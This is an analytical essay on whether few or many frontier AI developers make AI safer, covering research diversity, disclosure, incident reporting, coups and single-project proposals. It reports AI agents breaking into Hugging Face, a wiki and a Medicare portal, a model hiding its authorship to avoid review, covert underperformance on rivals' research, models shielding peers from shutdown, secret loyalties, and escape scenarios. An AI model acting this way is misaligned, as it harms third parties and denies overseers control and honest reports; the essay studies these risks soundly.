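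*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) finds that more attempts are worth making when the benefits of success are larger and each attempt is less likely to succeed. If each independent attempt costs $1 billion and has a 30% chance of achieving a success worth $10 billion, the fourth attempt adds about $1.03 billion in expected benefits and the fifth only $0.72 billion, so it is worth making four attempts. If success is worth $100 billion, it is worth making ten. Preventing a catastrophe would be valuable enough to justify many more, as long as there were that many different ideas and enough people to try them.

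### How different the developers' methods are

The main developers specialise in different safety methods. In 2022, Anthropic introduced a method in which an AI system judges a model's answers against written principles, and it has invested heavily in tracing how models work internally. OpenAI has studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and in 2024 it described a way to train models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. Google DeepMind has tested debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge picks the winner.

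But companies have often worked on the same safety methods. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked together on training from human preferences in 2017, and the whole industry came to use it. OpenAI researchers proposed debate in 2018, years before Google DeepMind tested it. Google researchers were testing AI feedback within about a year of Anthropic's paper on it.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven safety methods against seven possible problems to see how far the methods would fail under the same conditions. The three that are cheapest to add to current training are human feedback, AI feedback and supervision by weaker models. All three could fail under five of the seven problems: if capabilities jump suddenly, if a model learns early to fake good behaviour, if narrow harmful training spreads to other behaviour, if checking an answer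 is about as hard as producing it, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

Debate and representation engineering, which changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, overlap less in the conditions under which they fail. Dung and Mai think that combining them could prevent almost all of the seven problems, if the two are compatible. Their comparison rests on theoretical judgement instead of experiments, so the exact counts mean little. But it gives a plausible reason to worry about companies that describe their safety measures as several layers of defence. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, they would all fail in one of ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together.

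The analysis also suggests that another commercial developer wouldn't add much variety, because it would have the same reason to choose the cheap methods. One of the most distinctive proposals, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so private developers would probably fall behind if they adopted it. They think a publicly funded project would be better placed to try it. The variety of safety research may therefore depend more on who funds it than on how many companies do it.

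### Duplication, scarce researchers and secrets

Competing developers may duplicate each other's work instead of spreading their effort across the most useful ideas. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it makes success more likely, but competing firms can duplicate too much. AI developers have a commercial reason to duplicate safety work that also improves their products, such as making agents follow instructions, and to all neglect work on rare catastrophes.

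Skilled researchers may also be scarce. Suppose a serious attempt at one method needs 50 of them and only 150 exist. Three developers with 50 each can make three attempts, but ten with 15 each can't make any unless they work together. A single company with all 150 could also make three attempts, but its managers might put everyone on the method they liked best, or cancel the other two when money was short. With one attempt instead of three, the chance of success would fall from 66% to roughly 30%.

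The benefit of separate attempts also depends on whether developers share their results. If three developers each try one of the methods and keep their findings private, there is a 66% chance that at least one has a working method, but only a 2.7% chance that all three do. The 2.7% figure matters more when one unsafe developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If the developers share their findings, the chance that all three have a working method rises to 66%, the same as for a merged company that tried all three methods.

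Sharing safety methods can bring back the risk of shared faults. If every developer abandons its own method for the one that seems to work best, an undiscovered flaw in that method would affect them all, like a bad part in both of the reactor's pumps. Developers can reduce this danger by using the shared method alongside their own, though running both takes more computing power and staff.

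## What outsiders can see when few firms control frontier AI

Outsiders can react to a flawed safety method or a reckless developer only if they find out about it. They may need facts about a model, such as how often it cheats, or about the inside of the company, such as which systems its staff use and what has gone wrong. They may also need permission to test the model themselves.

Having more developers helps outsiders learn some of what they need to know. A company with rivals may publish facts about its models to win customers, but it has much less reason to publish embarrassing facts about its own conduct, and its rivals usually don't know them. Outsiders also need at least one developer to let them test its models. If each has an independent 20% chance of letting anyone study its best model, the chance that at least one does is 49% with three developers and 87% with nine. But studying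 one company's model reveals a limited amount about the others.

### Why companies might reveal their own faults

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why companies might disclose bad news voluntarily. Suppose four developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 40 and 10, and customers can verify any score that is published. If nobody publishes, customers expect the average, 52.5, from each. The best developer gains by publishing its 90. Customers now expect 40 from the other three, so the next developer publishes its 70, and the expectation falls to 25. Then the third publishes its 40, and everyone can tell that the developer that stayed silent is the worst.

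Even a monopolist would publish its safety results if its customers assumed the worst about anything it left out. But customers would also have to understand the results and care about them, which is less likely when the danger is a rare catastrophe.

Customers also have to know that the company has something to disclose. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that companies can hide bad results if they might simply not have any. Suppose results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share $q$ of developers have run the test, and those with results below $t$ stay silent. A developer with a result of exactly $t$ gains nothing by publishing if customers already expect $t$ from a silent developer:

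$$t = \frac{(1-q)\cdot\frac{1}{2} + qt\cdot\frac{t}{2}}{(1-q)+qt}.$$

The top line combines the developers without results, which average one half, with those hiding results, which average $t/2$. The solution is $t = \big(\sqrt{1-q}-(1-q)\big)/q$. If half of the developers have run the test, those with results below 0.41 stay silent. If 99% have run it, only those with results below 0.09 stay silent. A law requiring every developer to run the same test could therefore lead to most results being published, even if publication were voluntary.

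Rivalry also makes publishing more expensive, because a detailed safety report can show competitors how a developer trains its models. Suppose every developer has run the test, but publishing costs it the equivalent of 0.1 on the same scale. Developers with results below 0.2 then stay silent. If the cost is 0.3, those below 0.6 do. A developer without close rivals would have fewer secrets to protect but also less to gain from looking safer than somebody else. (Publishing capabilities can also make a race more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so more disclosure isn't always safer.)

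Evidence from other markets suggests that competition often isn't enough to make firms disclose what they know about their products. Alan Mathios found in 2000 that American makers of low-fat salad dressing used nutrition labels voluntarily, while most makers of fattier dressings didn't. When a law made labels mandatory, the fattiest dressings lost sales, so shoppers evidently hadn't assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles. Ginger Zhe Jin's 2005 study of American health insurance plans found that plans disclosed their quality to stand out from rivals, but had less incentive to do so in highly competitive markets. The chance of losing control of an AI system is much harder to measure and understand than fat content.

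### Scores for transparency

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose about how they build their models, how the models work and how people use them. Researchers at Stanford and other universities check each company against 100 indicators. For the latest edition, from December 2025, seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports and the researchers prepared the other six, including those on Anthropic and xAI, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*.

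| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

The drop in 2025 overstates how much more secretive companies became, because Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) changed some of the indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and scored several companies for the first time. One of those companies, xAI, tied for the lowest score, 14. IBM, which isn't a frontier developer, got the top score. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, came in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to lead.

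Companies that compete in the same market got very different transparency scores, so the number of rivals can't explain much of the variation. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* attributes the variation mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency. The type of customer may also make some difference, perhaps because businesses ask harder questions than the public does. On the indicators about how companies build their models, the four that sell only to businesses scored about five times as many points on average as the rest, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

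A company earns points on the index for disclosing a fact, whether the fact is reassuring or alarming, so it could score well with a dangerous model. The scores don't cover systems the company hasn't released.

### Models that only the developer uses

The public may not be able to use a developer's most capable system. In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went only to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the models, that its staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before the release. During internal use, Claude once tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

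Outsiders learned of this case because Anthropic chose to publish it, and such openness can make a company look worse than its rivals. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research organisation METR, includes 24 cases of misbehaviour found in public documents. Anthropic had disclosed 21 of them and OpenAI three. Anthropic may simply have published more, so these counts don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. The theory of voluntary disclosure holds only if people penalise companies more for staying silent than for disclosing bad news.

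Customers put the least pressure on developers over systems they can't buy. About 95% of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal model that OpenAI never intended to sell. A developer could also hide progress on such models from the other parties to a slowdown agreement. More competition for customers wouldn't necessarily reveal either problem.

### How the incidents of 2026 came out

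After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spend six days in its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published six weeks after the attack, describes the access they had. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had separately listed what a thorough investigation would need.

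| What METR thinks investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind most of the attack |
| Complete records of what agents did | About 1,300 records, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, as the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |

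OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, which left out earlier incidents in training and the period when the agents later broke into OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. To protect its intellectual property, it limited them to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning and cut some details of how it had trained the internal model. METR says that the unmarked cuts removed nothing important to its conclusions, and that OpenAI supplied more data each time the researchers returned.

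METR admits that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. Having more developers might make an investigator less dependent on any one of them, but the company that had the accident would still control the evidence. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wants investigators to have powers like those of the US agency that investigates plane crashes, which would remove the need for an invitation.

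The investigators also had too much material to read, a problem that deeper access wouldn't have solved. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, although about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR found no case of the model lying in its analysis but couldn't rule it out.

Outsiders revealed, without OpenAI's help, a separate incident that the company knew about but hadn't disclosed. In September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI said it had considered the case similar to misbehaviour it had already described, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of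 Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company refused to answer, according to Fortune (2026).

No US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report other serious harm, but those reports go to officials, not the public, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains. The European Commission confirmed it had received a report about the wiki incident but wouldn't say when.

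OpenAI then began publishing its own cases and had disclosed 19 by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an internal model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, though its written reasoning included doubts about whether this was ethical. The four cases OpenAI added in mid-October had all happened in June, and it didn't learn of three of them until August or September. So outsiders can't rely on even a completely honest developer to report its accidents promptly, because it may not have noticed them.

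An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian Medicare data portal on 18 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. Of the 84 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI took up to 55 to find the breach and at least 29 to report it. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email.

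According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the prime minister said OpenAI had taken "way too long", and OpenAI accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. But a law requiring a report within 15 days of discovery would have made the email arrive only about two weeks earlier. Better monitoring inside the company could have saved much more time. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep records of what agents did and which tools they could use, so that investigators can ask for them later. Neither monitoring nor record-keeping depends on how many developers there are.

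### Employees who speak out

Employees may know things that their company doesn't want to publish. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) bans retaliation against staff who report concerns in good faith and lets them report anonymously. But the company can change the policy. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, or risk losing their vested equity. The company then dropped the practice.

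California's SB 53 gives employees stronger protection because they can enforce it in court. It mainly covers staff responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks, so an engineer who came across a problem by chance might not qualify.

Having few developers makes speaking out riskier, even where the law forbids retaliation, because a researcher known for disclosing company secrets has fewer other places to work. But an employee who has already left, or who no longer wants a job at a frontier developer, has less to fear.

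### What rivals found in each other's models

Rival developers have the skills to test a model and little reason to play down its faults. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's public models with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse much more readily than its own models did, including with requests about biological weapons. But OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's models in many of the tests.

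OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's own reasoning models refused less often but made more things up. Anthropic's models followed a developer's rules well when a user tried to override them, but they resisted other attempts to get around their safeguards less well than OpenAI's reasoning models did. These differences would be harder to see if each company published only tests it had designed for its own models.

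With $N$ developers, there are $N(N-1)$ ways for one to test another, which is two with two developers and six with three. A monopolist has no rival to test it. But a developer needs its rival's permission to run these tests. Shortly before OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of testing each other's models, Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's general access to its models for breaking its terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing. Because the companies tested only released models, they learned little about each other's internal systems.

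### Who may use a frontier model for research

Anthropic caused a dispute over access when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the original system card, Fable would deliberately give weaker help with certain work on frontier AI development without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations (Willison, 2026). Critics accused the company of secretly sabotaging competitors. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes the former White House adviser Dean Ball, who thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior".

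Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within two days, but it ended only the secrecy, according to the system card's list of changes for 11 June. Fable still does not help with work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train large models. Users of its app now see a notice that an older, less capable model is answering instead, while software that connects to Fable directly normally receives a refusal with a reason.

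Anthropic defends the restriction by arguing that Fable could help other developers build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. That is a reasonable safety concern, but the restriction also protects Anthropic's business. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while denying it to others. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help competitors and that its serious mistake was doing so secretly.

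Secretly weakening Fable's answers would have been particularly harmful to outside testing. A researcher measuring how well Fable could automate AI research might have mistaken a weakened answer for the model's best and underestimated the danger. If the model had visibly refused, the researcher would at least have known that the result was missing.

Konwinski objects more broadly that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. When there are several frontier developers, a researcher turned away by one can try another, but OpenAI and Google also restrict the use of their models to build competing ones. An open-weight model gives researchers more independence, because its developer can't withdraw or secretly weaken copies they have already downloaded. For many kinds of safety research, one developer that publishes its weights could therefore be more useful than several that don't, despite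 the risk of misuse.

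## One project, and the danger of power in few hands

Researchers, customers and worried employees would have nowhere else to go if there were only one frontier developer. A single project is one organisation, usually backed by a state, that replaces all the competing frontier developers in a country or alliance. A government could create one by merging the existing companies or by closing all but the leader. Forethought's essay *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, by Davidson and Hadshar, compares a single project with keeping several developers. "Western" in the title mostly means American, because the essay assumes that nobody outside the United States and China will be close to building AGI.

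### What one Western project would change

A single project would have no Western rivals to race against. But teams inside it could still race each other, and regulation might restrain several companies nearly as well as combining them would. A single project would also lose some useful rivalry, since competing developers look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

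The effect on the race with China is unclear, since China could respond by merging its own developers. It might also try to slow the project down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most of the best AI chips come from.

Theft would probably become harder, because thieves would have fewer security systems to attack and the government would protect the project closely. But some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings rather than organisations. If a national project with 1,000 staff replaced three labs with 100 each, more than three times as many people could leak secrets. Such a project would also attract more determined thieves, perhaps earlier. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect it to do more to keep dangerous models from criminals and weaker states than from China.

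Concentration of power worries them most. A single project would have no competitors with the skill and motive to expose its misconduct. It could keep its best systems for itself, whereas competing developers have to sell theirs. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to several.

Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that a single project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They stress their uncertainty, and they put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many of their readers' estimates. They also think that getting a good version of either arrangement matters more than which one is chosen.

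Some people think the choice is pointless because rising costs will eventually leave room for only one developer. Davidson and Hadshar reply that two can survive if total revenue is more than double the cost of building AGI. If AGI cost each developer $200 billion to build and brought in $500 billion in total, two developers sharing the revenue equally would each make a profit of $50 billion.

### The replies on security and speed

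Several commenters on the essay think it underrates the security benefits of a single project. One says that several projects are only as secure as the weakest of them. Another imagines a thief who has a 50% chance of breaking into any one project. If there are three projects and the chances are independent, the thief has an 87.5% chance of breaking into at least one. Even if splitting the effort three ways lowers the chance for each project to 33%, the chance of breaking into at least one is still 70%.

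This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how secure each project could be. If government protection cut each project's chance to 5%, the combined chance for three projects would be 14%. One of the essay's authors replied that security only has to be good enough, and expected the US government to be able to protect two to five projects to a very high standard. Even then, several projects would carry more risk than one protected equally well.

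Another commenter argues that the essay should compare projects at the same level of capability, not on the same date. A single project may be a more tempting target only because its pooled resources have put it further ahead. At equal capability, the stolen model would be worth the same and the single project would be better defended. The authors reply that the decision to centralise would itself persuade China that AGI was worth stealing. That seems plausible if the project's declared purpose is to beat China, but less so if its purpose is safety.

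Commenters also disagree about how fast a single project would move. One expects it to be slow, and blames fusion power's slow progress on a faction that won most government funding for one type of reactor, the tokamak. Another thinks fusion was slow because it needed magnets and electronics that didn't exist yet. If a single project were slower, that could be an advantage, because safety research would have more time to catch up. A single project would also be easier to stop, because fewer people would have to agree.

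The essay's critics also argue that each extra project is another independent chance to build a dangerous system. One author replied that each is also another chance to find a solution, and would rather have five projects, two of which have learned to align AI with people's intentions, than one project with a two-in-five chance of learning it. This preference makes sense only if the two successful projects can help or restrain the other three. One critic doubted that companies would give competitors such valuable knowledge.

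### How a small group could seize power

Rulers have always depended on other people to work, pay taxes and fight. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores what might happen if AI and robots ended that dependence. Political and business leaders would have less reason to preserve democracy or share wealth, and AI companies could punish a whole country by cutting off its access to their systems. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and sees competition policy as a critical tool for preventing it.

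A small group could also seize power more suddenly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups describes three ways this could happen, and rival developers are a much better check on some than on others.

In the first, loyal AI replaces people who could refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. AI soldiers, officials and police trained to obey one leader wouldn't refuse. A developer could lose the same check on its leaders if AI replaced the employees who might object or warn the public.

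A second or third developer doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of a coup, because a head of government could give orders to systems from all of them. Suppose each supplier's systems have an independent 20% chance of obeying an illegal order. If the government buys from three suppliers and any one supplier's systems are enough for a coup, the chance that a coup is possible rises from 20% with one supplier to 49%. If a coup needs the systems of all three, the chance falls to 0.8%. To lower the risk, the government would therefore have to divide essential work among its suppliers, rather than just keep some as backups.

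The second mechanism is a hidden loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular person's or group's interests without its users, operators or auditors knowing. Researchers can already train open-weight models to have loyalties that can't be found by testing the models' outputs alone. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is presumably xAI's Grok 4, which users noticed in July 2025 was searching for Elon Musk's opinions. That loyalty, if it was one, was easy to spot because users could see the searches.

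Rival developers are a partial check on hidden loyalties. They have experts who could find one in a competitor's model and a commercial reason to announce it, and customers could then switch to another model. But a rival can normally test only the public version of a model, which may not be enough. Davidson and Hadshar also note that fierce competition could give a chief executive an excuse to skip internal checks, which would make a loyalty easier to plant.

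The third mechanism is exclusive access to the strongest systems, and it is the one that rival developers limit most effectively. A company's leaders would struggle to outmanoeuvre everyone else if two other companies had equally capable AI. For example, it matters less that Anthropic's founders control a majority of shareholder votes on most matters while OpenAI and Google have comparable models. This protection weakens if one developer gets far ahead or keeps its best model for internal use, or if the government takes control of all the developers.

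Rival developers protect people better against a company's executives than against a head of government. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that a government can also check an ambitious company, because it has far more force and can take the company over. A single project run by the government would have neither domestic rivals nor a separate government to check it.

A coup attempt could also lead to a loss of control. In *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion of the 2025 report, one contributor argues that plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily have people supervise it. A misaligned system could then take power for itself. So even someone who fears only loss of control has a reason to worry about who runs a single project.

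### Could several AI systems keep each other in check?

Some people hope that AI systems from several developers would restrain each other, much as countries form alliances against a powerful neighbour. Suppose the leading developer has 40% of the world's AI resources and three others have 20% each. The leader could overpower any one of them but not all three together. If its system escaped control, the others might be able to contain it. With only one project, there would be no comparable system to do so.

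Whether this works depends on how much easier it is to attack than to defend. Suppose all developers have equal resources, but an escaped system is three times as effective as a defending system with the same resources. Suppose also that escaped systems work together, and so do the defenders. If each developer has an independent 10% chance of losing control, the risks are as follows.

| Developers | Escapes needed to overwhelm the rest | Chance of catastrophe |
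|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 2 | 8% |

With three developers, one escaped system has a strength of 3 against the defenders' 2, so the extra developers only raise the risk of catastrophe. With five, the defenders have a strength of 4, so a catastrophe takes at least two escapes. But if attackers are ten times as effective, one escape is enough even with five developers, and the risk of catastrophe is 41%.

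One of the essay's critics believes that attackers would have a large advantage, because people die easily and an AI system could gain control by threatening a few of them. This argument would apply more to biological weapons than to cyberattacks, which defenders can sometimes stop by fixing software first. The hope of balance is therefore more plausible for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

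The defenders might also side with the system they are supposed to restrain. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from several American and Chinese developers. All eight sometimes disobeyed instructions in order to protect another model from shutdown, though nobody had asked them to protect it. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* repeated the main tests on five of the models and confirmed the effect. But the models protected a human employee from dismissal about as much as they protected an AI agent from shutdown.

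The comparison with human employees makes it less likely that a special loyalty among AI systems explains the results. This is only slightly reassuring, because a monitor that hesitates to get a dangerous system shut down is a poor monitor whatever the reason. The tests were also staged, so they don't show that models from rival companies would plan a takeover together.

Another problem is that models from different companies already make many of the same mistakes. If one flaw made all five systems in the example escape together, no defenders would be left, and the risk would be 10%, the same as with one developer.

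Even if the defenders won, the fight could be catastrophic for people caught in it. Two systems that attacked each other's data centres, power supplies and networks would also damage hospitals and food distribution. A rough balance of power might deter each side from starting such a fight, but it might not deter a system that expected its developer to shut it down anyway, because that system might have little to lose.

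### One builder with divided power

Some proposals keep a single builder but try to limit what it can do. In one that Davidson and Hadshar discuss, a central project would do all the pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. It would also test the models for catastrophic risks. More than five private companies would then adapt the models for particular uses and sell them. The project couldn't sell products, lobby or use its models to shape public opinion.

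This would end the domestic race to train bigger models while keeping some competition in price and service. Several skilled companies could also examine each model closely. But the project could still train AI agents for its own research, so it would have exclusive access to some of the most powerful systems. A flaw or hidden loyalty in the shared model could spread to every company's products. The project could also break its rules once it was powerful enough, and Davidson and Hadshar have seen no plan that seems close to robust enough to prevent this.

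A government could instead allow several developers and require them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. It could also require the leading developer to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model. This would limit the leader's advantage, but each sale would give another company a powerful model to protect from theft.

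Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a project that would divide control among countries. Its model is Intelsat, an international organisation set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban large training runs outside the project without the project's approval, and hire one or more companies to build the AI.

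The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Half the computing power would be outside the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights and have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

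These safeguards are more concrete than a promise to behave well, but the voting rules have a weakness. If companies, whose shares carry no votes, bought the whole 23% set aside for later investors and only the remaining shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two thirds alone. Only the requirement that other founders agree would stop it from deciding alone, and the proposal's draft treaty omits that requirement.

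Switches that let founders halt the project also involve a trade-off. If any founder can use them alone, each can stop a coup but can also halt the project to win a concession. If several founders have to agree, blackmail becomes harder, but so does stopping an abuse in time. Encryption protects stored weights, but the project needs usable weights to run the model, so whoever controls the working data centres would still have a lot of power.

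These complications may be worth accepting because the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone choosing that. Forethought argues that if the project's AI quickly built much more capable AI, the project might be able to disarm other countries and prevent them from catching up. Control by several democracies would make it harder for one leader to become a dictator. Forethought also wants the arrangement to be temporary, so that people can design a permanent one later with more time and better advice.

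Excluded countries would still have reason to steal the weights or attack the project, so the plan offers them a share of the project's profits and promises to respect their sovereignty. The plan's author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve the alignment problem and AI's self-improvement may be less explosive.

### Weighing the two dangers

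Someone choosing between one project and several has to judge how likely each danger is and how bad it would be. The chances in this table are invented. In the last two columns, loss of control counts as one unit of harm, and the totals show expected harm in hundredths of a unit.

| Arrangement | Loss of control | Seizure of power | Expected harm if both are equally bad | Expected harm if seizure is half as bad |
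|---|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 6% | 8% | 14 | 10 |
| Three developers | 10% | 3% | 13 | 11.5 |

Three developers are slightly better than one project if a seizure of power is as bad as loss of control, and one project is better if a seizure is half as bad. The choice changes when a seizure is 80% as bad. One commenter on the essay would rather have almost any human group in power than an AI system that took power from everyone. An author replied that it isn't obvious which is worse, since some dictatorships could be worse than extinction.

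People who agree about this can still disagree about how likely each outcome is. If loss of control were twice as likely under both arrangements, one project would be better unless a seizure of power were more than 1.6 times as bad as loss of control. But if a single project provoked China into racing so hard that the risk of loss of control in the first row rose from 6% to 10%, three developers would be better however bad a seizure was.

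One of the essay's authors later became more worried about racing, but still thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. That middle position is reasonable, though the design of either arrangement could easily matter more than the number of projects. In the example, dividing control of a single project well enough to halve its risk of a seizure of power would cut its expected harm from 14 to 10, if both dangers are equally bad. Regulation that lowered the three developers' risk of losing control from 10% to 7% would do just as well.

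## Safety records of aircraft makers and reactor vendors

There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how likely they are, but two other dangerous industries with few suppliers have kept accident records for decades. Boeing and Airbus make almost all the world's large airliners, and a handful of vendors design its nuclear reactors. Flying became much safer while the number of aircraft makers fell, which seems at first to be good evidence for concentration.

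### Fewer aircraft makers and fewer crashes

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) covers jets from 17 makers since 1958. Most of those makers have since merged or stopped making airliners, and only two major makers of large airliners remained after Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. The table gives the last ten-year average that Airbus reports for each generation of jets.

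| Generation | In service from | Main advance | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls | 0.04 |

The timing doesn't fit the idea that concentration caused the improvement. All four generations entered service before the 1997 merger. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) finds dramatic improvements in the first decade of the jet age, when many companies still made airliners. Fly-by-wire, in which computers pass on the pilot's commands and can block dangerous manoeuvres, spread after Airbus used it in the A320, at a time when Airbus was still challenging Boeing's dominance. (Airbus has a commercial reason to group aircraft this way, since it puts the 737 MAX in generation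 3.)

The rate also kept falling after the number of makers stopped changing. Boeing and Airbus dominated the market throughout 2006–2025, and by Boeing's count, fatal accidents per departure fell by 60% between the first and second halves of that period. Airbus counts three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights in 2025, or 0.09 per million. Both companies leave out the Air India crash that killed 260 people that June, because investigators hadn't yet classified its cause. Including it would raise Airbus' figure to 0.11 per million.

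Airlines seem to make a big difference to accident rates. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports that its members had 0.72 accidents of all kinds per million flights in 2025, compared with 1.32 for all airlines. Members and non-members buy largely from the same makers, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in training, maintenance, airports and national regulators.

### How the 737 MAX went wrong

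In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, with new engines that were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. Boeing had been planning a completely new aircraft. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August 2011, Boeing had decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, cites an analyst's estimate that updating the 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft.

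The new engines were too big to fit where the old ones had been, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, which could lead to a stall. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor failed, the software could force down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

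Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without simulator training. In 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing test pilot had already taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In 2015, a Boeing employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing did not change the design.

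The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), might have caught the problem, but it had handed much of the checking to Boeing. American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to check designs on its behalf. This way the FAA needs fewer staff and can use people who know the aircraft well. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

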